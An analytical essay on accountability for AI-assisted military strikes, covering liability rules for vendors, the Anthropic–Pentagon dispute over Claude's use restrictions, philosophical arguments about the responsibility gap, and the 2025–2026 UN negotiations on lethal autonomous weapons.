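Suppose the relatives of the fourteen people killed in the block of flats claim $300,000 for each death, $4.2 million in all, and the vendor has no immunity. The chances and costs below are invented, but they reflect how much the families would have to prove.

| Rule | Main thing to prove | Chance of success | Cost of claiming | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
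| Negligence | The vendor was careless in not testing old records | 20% | $1 million | 0.2 × $4.2m − $1m = −$0.16m |
| Strict liability | The program proposed the building | 60% | $0.5 million | 0.6 × $4.2m − $0.5m = $2.02m |
| Fund | The army's bomb killed civilians | 90% | $0.05 million | 0.9 × $4.2m − $0.05m = $3.73m |

Negligence is the liability rule that can reveal the most about the error, but a lawyer working for a share of the award would take the case only if the chance of winning were above about 24 per cent. Below that, nobody could afford to sue, so the vendor would pay nothing and its test records would never be disclosed.

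Strict liability makes the suit worthwhile, but the families could win without learning what went wrong, as with war torts. The vendor would have good reason to find out, since the next mistake would cost it another $4.2 million.

The fund is best for the families, but it deters vendors least if they all pay the same percentage, because a vendor that halves its errors saves nothing. Charging more for programs with more mistaken strikes would fix this, but somebody would have to investigate each strike. The fund could do that after paying the families, using money that would otherwise have gone to lawyers. None of the three rules punishes anyone, so they would have to operate alongside criminal law.

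### What Anthropic could and could not control

The main objection to all these proposals is that the military controls the data, the settings and the use of the software. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, shows the extent of that control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, which are largely undisputed.

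American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic, Claude's developer, to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a company out of defence contracts.

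Anthropic's restrictions were only contract terms, which the company could not enforce technically. It also could not directly see how the military used the model. The military version of Claude recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not see the scores. A supplier in that position cannot stop a strike or even learn that one has happened, so it would be unfair to hold it responsible for the decision to attack.

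The government's argument deserves more credit than the way officials pursued it. Elected governments wage wars and answer for how they are fought to voters and, under international law, to other states, whereas a company answers to neither. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that his under secretary, Emil Michael, held that the government, not individual firms, should have the final say on use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that military planners face uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. An officer in the middle of an operation needs to know that the software will work. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to particular operations, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

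The courts have disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had dropped its claim that the company had back-door access to its deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The judge also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel exclusion under a different law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the hearing in May that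 the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work".

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had, since 2018, reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

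If the government is right that it alone should decide how to use the software, it should also answer for that use and not blame the vendor after a strike. The vendor is still responsible for design. In one email to the Pentagon, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from understanding its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A supplier that knows its product this well can reasonably be held liable for failing to test it or to warn the customer. The vendor in the imaginary strike had control over testing, since its developers could have tested the software with old records at any time.

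### "A human makes the final decision"

Amodei gave Anthropic's position on approved strikes in an interview with Emily Chang on Bloomberg's *The Circuit*, which The Next Web reported on 10 June. Asked about the strike on the school in Minab, he called it "a really terrible thing to happen" and said the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He thought the company's principle that "a human makes the final decision" had been followed.

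The Next Web objects that he could not know this if he did not know how the military had used Claude. The principle is also weak, because the duty officer's twenty-second approval would satisfy it. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare did not cover this case either, because it applied only to attacks that no person approved. In a ScheerPost opinion article, the historian Vijay Prashad also argues that a human signature explains little, though his argument does not establish that Claude had any part in the strike.

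Press accounts conflict on Claude's role. In *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that Claude did not draw up lists of targets in Iran. Families in Minab could not determine what Claude did, and a liability rule should not expect them to. The rule could make the company that sells the complete system pay first, then let that company recover a share from the maker of any faulty component.

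### Would careful companies leave?

Critics fear that liability would drive careful companies out of the market and leave it to careless ones. Anthropic's case is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic lost its Pentagon work by refusing to change its contract, not because of liability. The refusal did the Pentagon little harm because it could switch vendors, and OpenAI stepped in the day after Hegseth's deadline, according to Channel 4 News. Switching would not let the Pentagon avoid a liability rule that bound every vendor.

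Strict liability could even favour careful companies. Suppose two vendors each propose 1,000 targets, one is wrong 100 times and the other 50, and the army's checks catch half of the errors. If each remaining mistake kills two civilians and the vendor owes $300,000 per death, the first vendor owes $30 million for its 50 remaining mistakes and the second owes $15 million for its 25. The careful vendor could spend up to $15 million more on testing and still offer the same price. But a company with few assets could undercut both and go bankrupt after the first large claim. This is the best reason for compulsory insurance, even if the state has to provide some of it.

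A company might still leave because of the publicity. For a vendor with many civilian customers, the damage to its reputation from being named in a lawsuit over dead children could outweigh the value of any defence contract. A fund would reduce that risk, since families could claim compensation without accusing a particular company.

The government could also prevent a company from leaving. Hegseth threatened to obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods. The act protects companies from damages for complying with such orders. That protection is fair to a company forced to remove a safeguard, but the families would then need to claim against the state.

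### Could a state hide behind its supplier?

Mariarosaria Taddeo, a professor at Oxford, told Channel 4 News that governments and AI companies might end up blaming each other for atrocities. New liability for vendors could make this easier. After a mistaken strike, a defence minister could cite the vendor's payment as proof that the software was at fault, and the public might lose interest in the commander who set the daily number of targets.

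Legally, a vendor's payment changes nothing about the state's own responsibility, but politically the risk is real. One safeguard would be to make the army and the vendor jointly liable, so that the families could collect the full sum from either and leave the two to divide it afterwards. If a court split the blame for the block of flats equally, each would owe $2.1 million. The army's half would be for the stale entry and the footage nobody opened, and the vendor's half for a program that nobody had tested on old records. To win a smaller share, each would have to produce evidence against the other. (The state would have to waive its immunity for this to work.)

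## Can responsibility be accepted in advance of a strike?

A court could split $4.2 million between an army and a vendor without deciding whether any person deserves blame. After the strike on the block of flats, it might be better to look for such a person among the people who had designed the program months earlier, tested it, written the rules for its use and decided to deploy it. Unlike the duty officer, they had time to think. If they used that time well, perhaps their judgment can be the basis of responsibility for strikes that nobody examines individually.

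### The argument that it cannot

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, wrote about learning machines in general rather than weapons. The argument has three steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if he controls it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to act on that knowledge.
2. A machine that learns from experience follows rules that nobody wrote, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict everything it will do.
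3. Some of its acts are therefore outside everyone's control, and nobody is responsible for them.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines and concluded that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close the gap.

The first step sets too strict a condition for responsibility. A man who fires a rifle over a crowded square cannot predict whom the bullet will hit, but he is responsible for the death because he knew the risk. Likewise, nobody could have predicted that the program would pick this block of flats, but the developers could have measured how often it picked outdated addresses. The argument is stronger when applied to a system that keeps learning in the field, because its error rate may change in ways that testing did not reveal.

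Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned but has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow's main premise is that a war is just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for deaths like these, and he considers three candidates. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army that the aircraft might choose badly, and the more freely it chooses, the less its choices can be attributed to them. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose this target, so punishing him for the attack would be unfair. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is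 unethical.

An army would probably answer that the commander accepts the risk, as he does when he fires long-range artillery that may miss. Sparrow replies that a shell does not choose its target. He thinks child soldiers are a closer comparison, since they are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too young to bear full responsibility.

With a decision-support system there is a fourth candidate for responsibility, the approver. The duty officer did not choose the building or decide how little time he had, so part of Sparrow's defence of the commander applies to him too. But he could have stopped the strike, which makes a complete responsibility gap less likely than with Sparrow's aircraft.

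### Somebody chose to deploy it

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, objects that this kind of argument overlooks the control a commander has. The commander decides whether the weapon flies, and so has some control over whether it harms anyone, even if the weapon determines whom. More generally, Himmelreich argues that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. Miller applies a similar idea in law by using a commander's duties to define control.

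The objection is convincing when the commander could foresee the kind of harm that occurred, but less so in Sparrow's example if every test had shown the aircraft sparing soldiers who surrendered. The commander would still have controlled whether it flew, but it would be hard to blame him for what it did. Himmelreich's reply therefore leaves open what the commander knew or should have found out. This question is more useful than whether he controlled the choice of target, because tests and records can help answer it.

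### Accepting a risk and accepting blame

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) ask whether an autonomous weapon distributes risk fairly, and they deny that responsibility is the crucial question. They borrow the idea of a tolerance level from engineering. A bridge has to withstand the floods that engineers can reasonably expect, and if a far worse flood destroys it, perhaps nobody is to blame. Similarly, a public authority could set the reliability that autonomous weapons must reach. If a weapon falls short, the people who built or fielded it are accountable. If it meets the standard and still kills a civilian, perhaps nobody is accountable.

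On this view, some wrongful deaths will have no culprit, but that does not make the weapon impermissible. That seems right, since people accept the same about honest mistakes by soldiers. The comparison with bridges has a weakness, though, because the people who cross a bridge benefit from it, while the families in the block of flats gained nothing from the program that put them at risk. Simpson and Müller could answer that civilians benefit if the weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers would, but an army could show this only by measuring the mistakes of both.

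In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that a senior officer could volunteer, before an autonomous weapon enters service, to accept blame and punishment for whatever it does. It is doubtful that this can work for punishment, because a mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence does not come to deserve it.

Kiener (2022), in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?*, rejects that proposal and defends a more modest one. People cannot make themselves blameworthy by declaring that they are, but they can make themselves answerable, much as they can give permission by consenting. They then have a duty to account for the harm to those it affected, and they can accept this duty before or after the harm happens. Kiener assumes for the sake of argument that a responsibility gap exists, and the proposal does not fill its hardest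 part, punishment. Of the other purposes of accountability, answerability best serves finding the truth, because the families would have someone who owes them an explanation and cannot say that another department was responsible.

### Blaming the organization

Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, considers groups as well as individuals. An organization with its own decision-making procedures can do things none of its members decided to do. On this view, the army itself can be to blame for the strike on the block of flats even if the database unit, the analyst, the officer and the commander each made only a small and excusable error.

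This fits the Minab case better than a search for one guilty planner. The American government had a note about the school for seven years, and the people who chose the target never saw it. It would be strange to excuse the government because each official was ignorant, when its own procedures had kept them ignorant. Still, a government can store a note without knowing what it says. The charge against it is stronger if someone designed a procedure to bring such notes to the planners and then let it decay.

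Taylor's approach does not produce an individual to punish, and penalties on an army fall largely on taxpayers. If only the army is blamed, individuals like the official who ignored three requests to repair the database may also escape the blame they deserve.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer the account of control that best supports a "yes". They adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person controls an act if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Their version has two conditions:

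- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in its design or use must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and that others may rightly hold him responsible for its effects.

The "system" here includes the people and procedures around the software. Neither condition requires anyone to press a button at the moment of attack, so a commander could satisfy both in advance.

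One way to test tracking is to change a fact that ought to matter and see whether the outcome changes. The duty officer approved the strike while children were playing in the courtyard, and he would also have approved it if the courtyard had been empty. The army had the footage, but its decision did not depend on what the footage showed, so tracking fails. Tracing to the officer is also weak. He knew he would have to answer for his approvals, but nothing on his screen showed how the program treated old records, and he had no time to find out.

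Responsibility traces more easily to the commander who set the daily number of targets. He had months to ask about old records. If he asked, heard that nobody had tested them and deployed the program anyway, he satisfies the tracing condition even though tracking fails. He is like a drunk driver, who has lost control by the time he hits a pedestrian but is responsible because he chose to drink and then drive. A commander can be accountable because he knowingly gave up control, so the claim in Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability requires meaningful human control is too strong.

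A more careful commander might send an autonomous weapon to destroy army trucks on a particular road for an hour, after good tests and a look at that morning's traffic. If it hits a civilian truck that resembles an army truck, he has accepted that risk in advance and can be asked to justify it. But suppose refugees turn onto the road after forty minutes. He did not take them into account, and the weapon may hit them unless its sensors can recognize them or somebody can call it off. Planners can accept responsibility in advance for errors they could foresee, but only while the situation remains roughly the one they judged.

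The tracing condition is easy to satisfy formally, because one well-informed person is enough. The person to whom responsibility traces must also have had the power to delay or refuse deployment, so an engineer who understands every weakness of the program but has no say in that decision should not count.

### Reviewing and testing the system

The oldest duty of this kind is in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. It requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States, which is not a party, has reviewed its own weapons since the 1970s. Each state carries out its own reviews and need not publish them, and few have described a regular review procedure.

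A review normally considers how a weapon is expected to be used, which for targeting software should include the approval procedure. An army that expects one officer to clear sixty entries in twenty minutes ought to test the program together with officers working at that pace, because the errors that matter are those that neither the program nor the officers catch.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead reviewers. Suppose the program is wrong about 5 per cent of current records and 80 per cent of stale ones, and that 2 per cent of the records are stale when the army tests it:

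error rate = 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 80% = 6.5%

Then the war begins, armed groups leave their known addresses, and the share of stale records rises to 20 per cent:

error rate = 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 80% = 20%

The error rate has tripled although nobody has changed the software. The commander would have known to watch the age of the data if the test had reported the two kinds of record separately. The 6.5 per cent figure alone would have falsely reassured him, and he could later cite it in his defence.

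### An official who signs for the system

A named official could accept the kind of answerability that Kiener describes. Before the program enters service, the official would sign a statement of its purpose, the conditions in which the army tested it, its known failures and the error rate at which the army will withdraw it. After a mistaken strike, the official would have to explain those choices to investigators and, as far as secrecy allows, to the victims' families.

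An official who approves one program in three months cannot claim, as the duty officer can, that there was no time to look, though signing could still become as empty as the officer's approval. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already relies on senior officials to approve most such weapons. The official's power to stop the program's use after deployment matters most, because without it the official would become another moral crumple zone.

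### Limits on time and area

Limits on where and for how long a weapon operates determine how much its commander can foresee. Suppose an autonomous weapon hunts army trucks in an area where two civilian trucks pass through each square kilometre every hour, and that it mistakes one civilian truck in 200 for a target. The expected number of mistaken attacks is

2 × area in km² × hours × 1/200

For ten square kilometres and one hour, the expected number of mistaken attacks is 0.1, which means about a 10 per cent chance of at least one if the errors are independent. For a hundred square kilometres and six hours, the expected number is 6, and at least one mistaken attack is almost certain. The second commander has accepted a much greater risk with the same weapon.

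Splitting the six hours into six one-hour missions would not reduce the expected number of mistakes if the traffic stayed the same. Shorter missions help because somebody can look at the road again between them and cancel the next one if refugees have arrived. With a cap of two attacks, the weapon can make at most two mistakes, even if the commander has badly misjudged the traffic.

An army could put similar limits on a decision-support system. A proposed target could expire after a day unless somebody confirmed it with new evidence, and the program could send an officer no more entries than he can examine in a shift. The eight-month-old record would then have expired long before it reached the duty officer.

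### Records that investigators can replay

An investigator who arrives a year after the strike will find a newer version of the program and a corrected database. To reconstruct what happened, she needs more than the log of what the officer opened. She also needs the program version in use that day, the records it drew on with their dates, the score and the threshold, a list of what the officer's screen displayed, and a history of who changed the settings and when.

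With such records she could run the program again on the same data and then change one fact at a time. If the score stays at 91 per cent when she makes the record one day old instead of eight months old, the program ignored age, and the developers and testers have to explain why. If the score falls sharply for old records but somebody had set the threshold very low, the inquiry turns to that person. Rerunning the program this way is the closest an inquiry can come to checking the tracking condition after the strike. A language model may answer differently each time, so the log must also preserve the original output.

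Armies will object to keeping such logs because they would be valuable to an enemy, which is a reason to store them securely. A commander could delete them, but judges could then draw adverse inferences against a state that lacked records it should have kept, as arbitrators did against Eritrea when it refused to identify its pilots.

### What the UN experts agreed

The UN expert group (GGE on LAWS) included several of these duties in its draft of December 2025. Under the draft, human judgement and control are needed to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international law. States should secure that judgement and control partly by having a human assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. The draft does not require this assessment for each target, so a commander could probably make it in advance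 for a whole mission.

Other clauses in effect address the arguments of Matthias and Sparrow. Under the draft, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning, and that people can deactivate it in time. Matthias argued that nobody is responsible for what nobody can foresee, and the draft prohibits using a system if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires.

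The draft keeps states and individuals responsible for their decisions throughout a weapon's life cycle, which would include design and testing. States must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations, and should provide understandable interfaces and train staff in what the weapon can and cannot do. But they must ensure individual accountability only "in accordance with their obligations under IHL" (international humanitarian law), so this clause would not produce a conviction where existing law would not.

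| Duty before a strike | December 2025 draft | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | States should review new systems, and major changes to targeting functions | Any duty to publish; sharing practices is voluntary |
| Testing | States should test, including with realistic simulations | A required level of reliability |
| Responsible official | A responsible chain of command | A named person |
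| Limits on use | States should limit target types, duration, area and number of attacks | Figures, or a rule for setting them |
| Decision logs | Nothing specific, though states must be able to investigate incidents | Any duty to record or keep data |

The wording on human control had already become weaker. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* says a November 2024 version prohibited using weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The December 2025 draft says only that such judgement and control "is needed". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair also moved the idea out of the section on existing law because it concerned duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move makes it easier for a government to argue that the law does not yet require human control.

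More changes came in the last week of talks. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair deleted a paragraph that Austria described as dealing with manufacturing and other issues. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. He also replaced a duty to ensure understanding with a duty to ensure that something "can be understood". This is a loss for advance responsibility, because a clear manual could meet the new duty even if nobody had read it.

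The experts adopted the final text on 4 September 2026. Greece had preferred the older phrase "human judgment and control" but accepted "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said that each state must carry out legal reviews only as far as its own obligations require. It also said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, according to another transcript. A foreign investigator trying to replay a strike would need some of that material.

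Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. More than 70 states had accepted the group's work as such a basis, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

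### The November 2026 conference

The Review Conference that met in Geneva from 16 November had to decide what to do with the text. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) summarizes a working paper of 4 November in which the United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument. The United States argued that existing law already applies, that governments can adopt and update voluntary rules faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate regimes for states that ratify it and states that do not. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians.

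The point about speed applies well to technical standards, such as how to test an image classifier. It applies less well to a duty to keep records, which does not go out of date when the software improves. Voluntary rules also disadvantage victims, because ignoring a voluntary rule on logs would not in itself make a state liable. Judges might still use the rule to decide what precautions were feasible.

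Russia also maintained that existing law is enough and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations throughout the week and kept observers, including the European Union, out of the formal talks, so delegates continued informally. European diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

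According to Jurist, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states at the conference that supported a protocol or were open to one. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and Stanciuc reports that some of the leading supporters softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

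On 21 November the parties reached a deal that extends the experts' work to 2028 and lets them "elaborate" an instrument. According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. A treaty is still possible, but only if governments that have just refused to negotiate one change their minds.

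### Are decision-support systems covered?

A program that only proposes targets to a person is still outside the talks, but the definition that the experts adopted in September makes the boundary less clear. It covers weapons and technical components "operating together" if the whole can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator stepping in. Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording, read literally, could cover parts of a network merely because they can contribute to an autonomous attack. States might then have to review those parts under Article 36, though Sari finds it unclear whether the experts intended this.

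On that reading, whether the definition covers targeting software depends largely on how an army connects it. The program that proposed the block of flats remains outside the definition if it sends its list to a person, who then orders a pilot to attack. But if the army links the program to armed drones and adds only an approval button that the army can switch off, the combined system may fall inside, because the definition is based on what a system can do.

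The definition also treats advance choices by humans differently according to how specific they are. In the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that choosing a class of targets, within which the system decides what to attack, does not exclude a weapon from the definition. He distinguished this from choosing a specific group that the attackers have identified, such as a particular formation. A commander who orders attacks on "tanks", rather than judging one particular column to be a target, leaves part of the judgment to the machine.

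Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for decision-support systems: include them in the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. They recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed and that any such effort build on the work already done on human control. Adding decision-support systems to the Geneva talks would be risky, because a forum that could not agree to negotiate about weapons is unlikely to agree sooner on the software behind them. A separate process could start with less controversial duties, such as dating every record and keeping a log. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, discuss a new UN forum on military uses of AI, which might be a suitable place for that process.
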